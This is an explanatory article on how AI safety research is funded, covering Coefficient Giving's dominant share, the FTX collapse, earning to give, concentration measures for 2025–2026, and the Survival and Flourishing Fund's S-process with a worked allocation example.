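# Concentrated funding in AI safety, and when earning to give is the better choice

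## Who pays for AI safety work, and how the question arose

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including on a global scale. Much of this work earns no revenue, so groups that study how AI models might deceive their users, and think tanks that draft rules for AI developers, rely largely on donations. Most of those donations have come through one organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

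Concentration is the degree to which a few funders hold a field's money or decide how it is spent. Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder in AI safety, meaning that it is far larger than all the others. Since at least 2015, people who want to help the field have argued over whether, given this concentration, their donations still matter and whether they would do better to work in the field than to earn money to give to it. Their answers have changed with the amount of funding available or expected, which has varied widely.

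### What donations pay for

*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists a fair sample of the work that donations fund. METR, which tests AI models, relies on donations to measure how long a task a model can complete. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on AI regulation by the American states also relied on them. Donations also fund training, including the MATS fellowship for new researchers and BlueDot Impact's courses. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they had to find hundreds of technically trained staff, and many of the recruits came from non-profits and had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. 80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient, where the guide's writer used to work, which is a reason to discount the writer's enthusiasm for grantmaking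 more than the list of grantees.

AI companies also pay for safety research, out of investment and revenue. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early attempt to total the field's funding, counted their teams at $300,000 a year per researcher, including overheads and computing. Measured spending therefore rose significantly when several key researchers left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though the field's output may have risen much less. Governments pay as well, sometimes jointly with donors. A 2023 survey, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, reports that the US National Science Foundation committed $10 million to AI safety research for 2023 and another $10 million for 2024, with $5 million of that coming from Coefficient.

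Coefficient Giving (2025) uses a familiar argument from economics to explain why donors should pay for safety even though AI companies are much richer. A company that advances its technology collects the reward quickly and keeps it, whereas the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competition pushes each company to spend too little on safety. Coefficient Giving is itself a philanthropic organisation, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The argument does not establish how large the funding gap is, or how much of it governments could fill.

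### One grant, from donor to organisation

Most of the money behind Coefficient's grants comes from Moskovitz, who made it at Facebook and at Asana, a software company. He and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders propose the gifts. Coefficient recommends almost all of these grants, according to Forbes India. This makes it a grantmaker, a person or organisation that decides which projects receive philanthropic money, whether or not the money is its own.

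Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, had noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought IAPS was well placed to run one that taught practical policy skills, and suggested it. IAPS had done research until then but had already considered a fellowship, and his advice and the grant led it to launch one.

Before making a grant, a grantmaker in Hazell's position usually judges the plan and the people, talks to outside experts or the applicants' former colleagues, decides whether to attach conditions, and gets approval from someone senior. In AI safety, this process relies more on judgement and conversation than on calculation, because it is hard to measure how much a fellowship lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Some money is regranted, which means that a funder gives it to a person or fund that chooses the final recipients. Coefficient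 has supported the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, in this way.

Hazell supplied part of the idea as well as the money. Concentrated funding therefore affects which projects people think of starting, and a second funder with the same views and advisers would do little to change that.

### The first decade and the "funding overhang"

In 2014, two institutions did nearly all the work called AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million, by AI Impacts' count. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced awards of about $7 million to 37 research teams, with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (now called Coefficient). Spending across the field reached $3.3 million that year and about $6.6 million in 2016, when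 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme.

Accounts of the field's growth usually start with 80,000 Hours' figure of around $9 million for 2017, which calls for some caution. AI Impacts made a forecast for the same year in February, $10.5 million in one version, but it included company teams and AI Impacts called it "a very loose guess". The $9 million also can't cover every gift that donors made with safety in mind, because Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit alone in 2017, as Forbes India reports. OpenAI then presented itself as a safety-minded laboratory. Counting that gift as AI safety funding makes the year's total about four times as large.

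Coefficient had grown out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By then its grants for all causes had reached $200 to $300 million a year, and it kept them at that level for several years while it built up staff. Because the fortune behind it kept growing while its grants did not, people came to believe that money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, and this belief shaped career advice for years.

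80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) states the belief most fully. Members of the effective altruism movement try to use their donations and careers to do the most good, and the movement supplied most of AI safety's early donors. The article estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, of which AI safety was only one. Good Ventures accounted for $22.5 billion and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, for $16.5 billion. Donors were actually giving about $420 million a year, roughly one per cent of the amount committed.

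The article illustrated the funding overhang by comparing the income that the committed money could yield indefinitely, at 2 per cent a year, with the cost of employing the people available. For 2015, it assumed 2,500 people, with donors paying 30 per cent of them $100,000 a year each, for a yearly wage bill of $75 million. The $10 billion committed would yield $200 million a year, leaving an overhang of $125 million. For 2021, with 7,500 people and $50 billion, the wage bill would be $225 million and the yield $1 billion, leaving an overhang of $775 million. 80,000 Hours called these numbers "semi-made-up" and warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent.

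### FTX and the shortage after it

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away his whole fortune, which Forbes put at $24 billion in mid-2022. Sempere (2022) estimates that the wealth aligned with effective altruism peaked around that time at close to $50 billion. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with a first-year target of between $100 million and $1 billion in grants. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million to recipients ranging from a vaccine start-up to effective altruist organisations (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

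AI safety's share of FTX's money was smaller than the headlines suggested. The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 organisations connected with AI, a figure repeated in *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI*. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company. That leaves about $30 million for the other organisations, which is also the amount the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety.

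FTX failed in November 2022. On 10 November, the Future Fund's staff resigned and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed, Reynolds (2022) reported the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The amount the fund had already paid out is less certain than the amount it had awarded. Reuters put its spending at $132 million, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

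Some recipients then had to give money back. The managers of the bankrupt estate worked from a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by the whole FTX group and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from within Coefficient that quotes the court-appointed examiner, adds that many recipients of less than $50,000 had also received demands. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist projects, announced in *EV updates* that it had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. That payment may be part of the $70 million.

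The loss of FTX alone does not explain the shortage that came next. Without its founders' $16.5 billion, the 2021 total is about $30 billion, for which the overhang formula still gives a surplus of about $370 million a year. Falling technology shares had also reduced that remainder, but the size of the fall was disputed. Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion in November 2022, while Moskovitz endorsed a tracker whose figure was about double that of Forbes. The formula's main weakness is that it counts a fortune as if it were already paying salaries, although the money employs nobody until someone approves the grants.

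*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes signs that funding became scarce in 2023. In July, alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years they lacked projects and people to fund, and that this had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, received about 600 applications. The Long-Term Future Fund expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months, partly because Coefficient was replacing its direct support with an offer to match other people's donations. The survey notes that many applications do not prove a shortage, since nobody outside the funds knew how many of the rejected ones were good.

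Coefficient, the dominant funder, meanwhile planned to raise its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million, but it was short of staff. Its AI teams could not evaluate every plausible grant, and only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical safety. The smaller funds had grantmakers but not enough money, so a researcher turned away in 2023 could have been rejected for lack of money there or lack of staff at Coefficient.

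Spending then rose steeply. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Coefficient gave $63.6 million in AI safety grants in 2024. 80,000 Hours reports over $400 million from Coefficient alone in 2025, and over $1 billion planned for 2026. Coefficient gave 80,000 Hours the 2025 figure privately and had not published it by August 2026, so outsiders can't see which grants it covers. A wider definition of AI safety may explain part of the sixfold increase, but it would have to be much wider to explain all of it.

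Coefficient Giving announced its new name on 18 November 2025 and explained it as part of a plan to advise more donors. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. Its programme areas became funds that other donors could join. The partnership with Good Ventures continued, and Coefficient expected it to grow.

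### Earning to give

A person without a fortune can still become a donor by choosing a job largely for its pay and giving away a substantial part of the salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. They contrast it with direct work, a job such as research, policy or grantmaking that is itself meant to reduce the risk. The appeal of earning to give is clearest when a field is small and has little money. In 2014, a programmer who gave $100,000 a year could have supplied nearly six per cent of the total that AI Impacts counted. Few people could have expected to add that much by joining one of the two institutes.

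Earning to give lost support as very wealthy donors entered the field. 80,000 Hours argued as early as 2015 that money for AI safety and similar causes had outgrown the supply of people, and in 2021 it said the scarce skills were thinking of good ways to spend large sums, running big projects and evaluating grants. The programmer's $100,000 is one four-thousandth of the $400 million from one funder in 2025.

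Bankman-Fried was the most famous practitioner of earning to give, and Kahn notes that he often told journalists he had gone into finance only because of it. His fraud made the advice look naive or worse. But FTX's collapse also removed the main reason for thinking that the field did not need ordinary donors. By late 2023, the *Observations* survey tentatively suggested that it might be an especially good time to give, because new money would probably close the funding gap before long.

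Such arguments often conflate two questions with different answers. Whether funding in the field is too concentrated depends on who can veto a project and what happens if the dominant funder changes its mind or makes a mistake. The choice between earning to give and working in the field depends on a person's pay and skills, and on whether the field is short of money or skills. In 2023, someone able to judge technical grants might have done the most good on Coefficient's staff, while a well-paid engineer without that skill could have donated to help close the Long-Term Future Fund's monthly funding gap.

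Where a donor's money should go is a separate question, and it arises even for someone who has settled on direct work and gives away a tenth of a modest salary. The answer depends on the marginal dollar, the next one spent, which may do far more or far less than the average dollar before it. If a gift leads Coefficient to give the same organisation less, which is called displacement, the donor has in practice paid for whatever Coefficient does with the money it saved. Displacement can happen even in a field everyone agrees is too concentrated, and a gift can avoid it even in a field with money to spare.

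## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of what the known philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025. Its grants will more than double in 2026, but its share will probably fall to between 54 and 67 per cent because other funders are growing and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is starting to give. The range is wide because several funders have published only targets. The share also depends on what counts as AI safety funding, and on whether a grant is credited to the person who owns the money or to the organisation that chose the recipient.

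### Thirteen funders

The most complete list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. Manifund last updated it on 1 November 2026 and warns that many entries are best guesses from public information. The table shows the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars and combines the six smallest funders.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
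|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; $130 million in preparation by June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | Its plan in August; over $60 million raised by then |
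| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants already recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient adds the public grants of two funds, $324.3 million from one for AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. It therefore includes some work on other dangers and misses unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $351 million, which would make Coefficient's share of the 2025 total 69 per cent. On the same basis, Coefficient reports $168 million for 2024, far above the outside estimate of $63.6 million. Its AI grants therefore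 roughly doubled in 2025, and most of the apparent sixfold rise came from comparing a low count for 2024 with a fuller one for 2025.

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, so it seems likely to meet its forecast of over $1 billion for the year. It counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Many of the new grants last several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Kairos (2026), which trains newcomers to the field, announced $50 million over two years. These three grants total about $188 million, or about $83 million per year. Counting only one year of each grant toward 2026 would reduce Coefficient's share for that year by about three percentage points.

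The other 2026 figures are much less certain. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme he heads covers AI model safety as well as engineered pandemics, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much will go to work that the other funders would call AI safety.

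Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. It first reported directing over $50 million in 2025, and later over $75 million. Both figures include work outside AI, such as nuclear policy. For 2026 it now promises only a "substantially bigger" amount. In the summer, some estimates put its 2026 giving at $350 million, based on doubling the increase in the total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That method works only if the website was up to date in December. The $200 million target that Longview gave in its hiring materials and later removed is the safer guess.

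Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, says its $100 million is a maximum that covers both grants and investments, in animal welfare as well as AI. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, publishes no annual totals, but it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if Astralis spent all of that in 2025, Coefficient's share for the year would drop only to 69 per cent.

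The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, publishes the most detail. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants worth $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) counts about $29 million of that as AI funding. About $9.7 million was pledged to match other people's donations, and the fund pays it only if the recipient finds those donors. The fund expected to recommend $14 to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63.13 million. Much of the difference came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and supplied $29.03 million.

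### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, which is its giving divided by everyone's giving. The Herfindahl index also takes account of how the remaining money is spread. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share, s₂ is the second's, and so on for all n funders. H equals 1 with a single funder and 1/n with n equal funders, so 1/H is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

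In 2025, Coefficient's share was 409/566, or 0.72, which contributes 0.52 to the index when squared. Longview's share of 0.11 contributes about 0.01, and all the other funders together contribute less than that. The index is therefore 0.54, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders. For 2026, Coefficient's expected share of 0.54 contributes 0.29 and the other twelve funders about 0.04, which makes 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Coefficient alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the index in 2025 and nearly nine-tenths in 2026. The index therefore adds little information beyond the largest share, and a mistake about a small funder would barely change either figure.

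Errors in the estimates for middle-sized funders matter more. The summer estimates were $1 billion for Coefficient, $350 million for Longview, $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $100 million for Macroscopic and $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (the midpoint of a $20 to $40 million range). On these figures, Coefficient's share is 58 per cent and the index is 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 funders of equal size. With the November figures for the same five funders, Coefficient's share is 62 per cent and the index is 0.43, mostly because the estimate for Longview is lower.

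The next table shows both measures under different ways of counting. The largest funder is Coefficient, or its main donors, except where the table names another.

| What the total includes | Largest share, 2025 | Index, 2025 | Largest share, 2026 | Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen funders | 72% | 0.54 | 54% | 0.33 |
| Only the five named above | 77% | 0.61 | 62% | 0.43 |
| All thirteen, cautious figures for 2026 | 72% | 0.54 | 67% | 0.46 |
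| All except the OpenAI Foundation | 72% | 0.54 | 62% | 0.42 |
| All thirteen, grouped by whose money it is | – | – | 56% | 0.35 |
| All thirteen plus $300 million of company research | 47% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.25 |
| All thirteen plus OpenAI's product credits | – | – | 44% (OpenAI) | 0.32 |

The cautious figures replace targets with better-supported amounts: $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis, and the 2025 totals for Longview ($75 million) and Macroscopic ($30 million). These funders will probably give more than that by December. But Coefficient's $1 billion is by far the best supported of the large forecasts, and its share would rise if other funders gave less than forecast. Concentration is likely to fall between 2025 and 2026, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

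### Companies, governments and borrowed money

Counting the safety teams inside AI companies lowers Coefficient's share considerably. Their cost is hard to establish, so the table uses an illustrative 1,000 researchers, divided equally among three companies, at an equally illustrative $300,000 each, AI Impacts' 2017 rate. On these assumptions, Coefficient supplies less than half the money in either year. With today's pay and computing, a researcher probably costs far more than $300,000.

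A total that measures how much safety research takes place should include these teams. But METR and think tanks can't draw on Google DeepMind's payroll. The philanthropic total is therefore the relevant one for organisations that depend on donations and for donors deciding whether to help them.

Company gifts also make concentration harder to measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, electric grids, community banks and similar organisations use its cyber-defence models. The commitment consists of credits for OpenAI's own products, to be used over six months. If the credits were counted at face value in 2026 and added to the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, OpenAI would replace Coefficient as the largest funder of AI safety. Coefficient would be second with 35 per cent,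 and the index would hardly change. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value and can't pay a safety researcher's salary, so they are a poor substitute for grants.

Government grants have a smaller effect. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Schmidt Sciences is also one of Manifund's thirteen funders, so adding the whole fund (about $34 million) would count its contribution twice, but would still reduce Coefficient's 2026 share by only one percentage point.

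Double counting among the thirteen funders is also small. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which also makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Visible overlaps like these total at most about $16 million in 2026. Moskovitz has also promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. If Coefficient's $1 billion already includes that and his $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the overlap is about $50 million, which is under 3 per cent of the total.

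So far, each grant has counted towards the organisation that chose or recommended it. Longview's total includes its clients' money, Coefficient's includes the money of all the donors it advises, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's includes Moskovitz's $29 million. If the money is grouped by owner instead, Moskovitz's contributions to the two smaller funds count towards his and Cari Tuna's share. Coefficient also directs other donors' money, so the couple's share depends on how much of Coefficient's funding is theirs. They account for 56 per cent of the 2026 total if they supply all of it, and 45 per cent if other donors supply a fifth of its AI grants that year. In either case, Coefficient makes the decisions on 54 per cent of the total.

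Longview Philanthropy's clients are harder to count as separate funders. If 20 of them gave $10 million each, counting them separately would lower the 2026 index only from 0.33 to 0.32. Attributing all their giving to Longview overstates its control, since clients can reject its advice. Longview has full discretion over smaller sums, such as its *Frontier AI Fund*, which raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations.

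Grouping grants by who owns the money is more useful to someone who fears that a fall in Meta's share price, or one couple changing their minds, could cut off the field's funding. Counting the organisations that make decisions is more useful to an applicant whom Coefficient has rejected. Neither method shows how independent those decisions are. For example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024. Longview may advise its clients to fund quite different projects, but it relies partly on Coefficient, the dominant funder, for its own running costs.

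### Which grantees could replace the money

An individual organisation could learn little about its own position from even a perfect figure for the whole field. If grantees' only income is from these thirteen funders, their average dependence on Coefficient, weighted by budget, equals Coefficient's share of total funding, which is 54 per cent in 2026. One group can reduce its dependence by winning a grant from Longview, but if Longview's budget is fixed, that money is no longer available to others. The average falls only if other funders' giving grows faster than Coefficient's, or if grantees find money outside the field.

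Individual grantees can be far from the average. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start, so its share is 100 per cent and Resolution's index is 1. Resolution intends to raise money from several sources once it can show results, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and donors enriched by Anthropic's share sale as likely new funders in the field.

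A high share matters less if another funder would step in, so dependence is better measured by how much of the lost money a grantee could replace before its reserves ran out. Resolution is unlikely to replace much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, its largest ever, totaled $63 million across 115 grants. Only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more than $108 million to the entire field this year, and Longview would have to persuade its clients.

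Most of the larger funders are also hard to approach. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. Longview invites proposals from time to time but had no open call on 1 November. Manifund lists six funders that take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and four of the small ones. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, which is about a sixth of the money outside Coefficient and less than Coefficient has promised to Resolution alone. An organisation with good contacts could reach the other funders, but one with no contacts at Longview or Macroscopic would struggle.

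Kairos faces a milder version of the same problem. It had three employees in January 2026 and expects 18 by the end of the year, and Coefficient's grant comes to $25 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest listed grant in 2025 was about $2 million, to the AI Futures Project, and its average grant was $390,000. Kairos would need 64 grants of that average size to replace one year of Coefficient's money. It could survive on much less by dropping its newest programmes, since it ran its earlier ones with a tiny team. It also credits Coefficient with "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its plans, so another funder might have wanted Kairos to become a different kind of organisation.

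Small grantees are in a better position. IAPS, the policy institute whose fellowship began with a suggestion from Coefficient, also received $572,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, $300,000 of it as a matching pledge. An average grant from that fund could support a team of two or three people, but the team would still need enough cash to last until the decision. Applications for the 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the results came out on 30 September. Lightcone Commons hopes to shorten such waits with monthly rounds, but it is still completing its first round.

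Counting an organisation's funders can also make its funding look more evenly spread than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a technical research non-profit: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. If all five had given equal amounts, the index for its budget would be 0.2. FAR.AI does not say how much each gave, but other records suggest the contributions were very unequal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, about 3 per cent of the total, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge.

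Two of the other supporters usually make small grants. Schmidt Sciences made 27 AI safety grants worth about $10 million in 2025, an average of $370,000. In a recent round, the AI Safety Fund gave just over $5 million to 11 grantees, or about $450,000 each, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The AI Safety Fund gets its money from AI companies and from donors including Tallinn, so it is not fully separate from FAR.AI's other listed supporters. If those two funders each gave FAR.AI an average-sized grant, they and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together supplied about $1.7 million, under 6 per cent of the total. Coefficient probably supplied most of the rest, though the Center for Security and Emerging Technology may also have made a large grant.

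The academics and independent researchers whom FAR.AI funds also depend on Coefficient. Their grants are paid for by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking*. A Berkeley researcher with one of these grants is funded by FAR.AI on paper, but would lose the money if Coefficient stopped paying for the programme. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. At AI Impacts' old rate, $1.7 million would pay for about six of them for a year.

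## Jaan Tallinn and the other independent funders

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, is the best-documented large donor to AI safety outside Coefficient Giving. His donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, and he backed about $34 million of recommendations in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund in both 2025 and 2026. He and several smaller funders can keep a small organisation running after Coefficient rejects it. None of them could take over Coefficient's largest grants, and some rely partly on money from Coefficient or Dustin Moskovitz.

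### Tallinn's pledge and what he gave

In 2020, Tallinn pledged to donate for five years, with a yearly minimum that depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2024, the final year, the minimum was $42 million, or 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year of $2,100 (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). His donations funded $51 million of "endpoint grants", meaning grants to the organisations that do the work. He spent another $2 million on administration and grantmaking software.

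Using the year's lowest price made the promise easier to keep, because Tallinn would not owe money that a crash had wiped out. Even if ether had traded at $4,000 on every other day of the year, making 20,000 coins worth $80 million, the minimum would still have been $42 million. Grantees bore the risk instead, since each $100 drop in the year's lowest price cut the minimum by $2 million. The pledge and its formula expired at the end of 2024.

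By the end of March 2025, Tallinn had made over $4 million of further endpoint grants and had pledged at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round. He ultimately committed nearly $25 million in that round, excluding conditional matching pledges. Adding the $4 million to that figure might count some money twice, because the round's total includes $6.15 million that recipients already had, some of which may have been paid in the first three months of 2025.

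In the 2026 main round, Tallinn supplied $34.10 million, almost the same as in 2025, so the whole increase came from Moskovitz. Tallinn is also funding three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $2 to $4 million in each and to announce the results by the end of November. AI safety groups will probably receive little of that money.

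### The fund's rounds

Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding its rounds to his yearly totals would count the same dollars twice. The table adds up each year's rounds, in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2024 come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | Rounds | Fund's estimate beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1–2 | 2.0 |
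| 2020 | 2 | 3.3–4.5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 17–22 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 2 | 13–18 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 19–31 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 6–19 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 10–20 | 34.9 |
| 2026 | main round only | 14–28 | 63.1 |

In 2024, the rounds came to less than half of Tallinn's $51 million. The $27 million difference is an unreliable measure of what he gave outside them. Some grants from the late 2023 round probably reached their recipients in 2024, and Tallinn mentions 2024 grants that were slow to go out. The table also omits grants from the Initiative Committee, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up in 2024 to make grants without waiting for applications. But the table includes some money from other people. For example, the fund worked with more than one funder in the second round of 2023.

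The rounds' total more than doubled in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. Tallinn did not cut back, even though he measures his pledge in cryptocurrency. The increase of $24 million was close to the about $30 million that FTX's Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The comparison is rough, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports other causes and its 2023 total includes $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants organised.

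Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimate. Tallinn evidently decides the amount after seeing the recommendations, so the announced budget is a poor guide to what applicants will receive.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The fund chooses grants using what it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Recommenders judge the applications, and they change from round to round. There were twelve recommenders in 2025.

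Each recommender draws a curve for an application, showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downward, because an organisation's first $100,000 may pay its only researcher, while its tenth $100,000 may pay for a better office. The recommenders discuss the applications and redraw their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. Software combines the curves and simulates the resulting grants many times under different assumptions about whom he trusts. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

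For a recommender spending alone, the rule is to give each dollar to the applicant for whom it has the highest value. If vᵢ(x) is the value of the next dollar to applicant i, who already has x dollars, the recommender stops when the budget runs out and

vᵢ(xᵢ) = λ for every applicant who received money, and vᵢ(0) ≤ λ for everyone else.

Here λ is the value of the last dollar spent. Moving a dollar from one applicant to another would then gain nothing.

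Suppose a funder has $500,000, two recommenders called Ada and Ben, and three applicants. To keep the arithmetic simple, Ada and Ben score each successive $100,000 instead of drawing smooth curves.

| Applicant | Ada's scores for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 7, 5 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Think tank | 8, 4, 1 | 7, 3, 1 |
| Training course | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 6, 4 |

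The funder scores the recommenders in the same way, giving Ada 10, 8, 6 and 4 for successive $100,000 amounts that she directs, and Ben 9, 5 and 3. The five highest scores are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, so Ada directs $300,000 and Ben directs $200,000.

If they spent their shares separately, Ada would give $200,000 to the lab and $100,000 to the think tank, and Ben would give $100,000 each to the course and the think tank. The think tank would get $200,000, although neither of them places much value on its second $100,000. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes the rule that prevents this on his new platform, which uses the same basic process as the fund. When two people want to make the same grant, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Ada therefore pays $60,000 of the think tank's first $100,000 and Ben pays $40,000. Ada gives the $40,000 she saves to the lab, where she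 scores the next dollars at 5, and Ben gives his $60,000 to the course, where he scores them at 6. The lab ends up with $240,000, the think tank with $100,000 and the course with $160,000.

Ada would not have given the course anything, but Ben's support was enough. Real grants follow the same pattern. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1,561,000 from one group of recommenders and only $46,000 from another. An organisation that divides opinion can do well under this system if someone with a budget likes it a lot.

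The fund also includes a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, weighting each person equally. In the example, the average scores for the first $100,000 are 7.5 for the think tank and 6 for each of the others. The think tank would therefore come first, although neither Ada nor Ben ranked it first. In 2025, the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the round, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI. It gives some money to applicants that many recommenders like moderately, but most of the round still depends on the enthusiasm of individual recommenders.

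### Tracks and speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its recommenders into tracks. In 2025 the main track had six, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. The Freedom Track looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. But every recommender can support any eligible application, so a track's name doesn't determine what its recommenders fund. The fund expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 to $4 million in 2025. Its three recommenders directed $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

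The choice of recommenders can matter a great deal to an applicant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $54,000 in the main 2024 round and about $1.6 million in 2025, though $1.39 million of that was a matching pledge. The difference may also reflect changes in its needs. Grantees have to apply again each round, often to different people, so they can't treat a grant as regular income.

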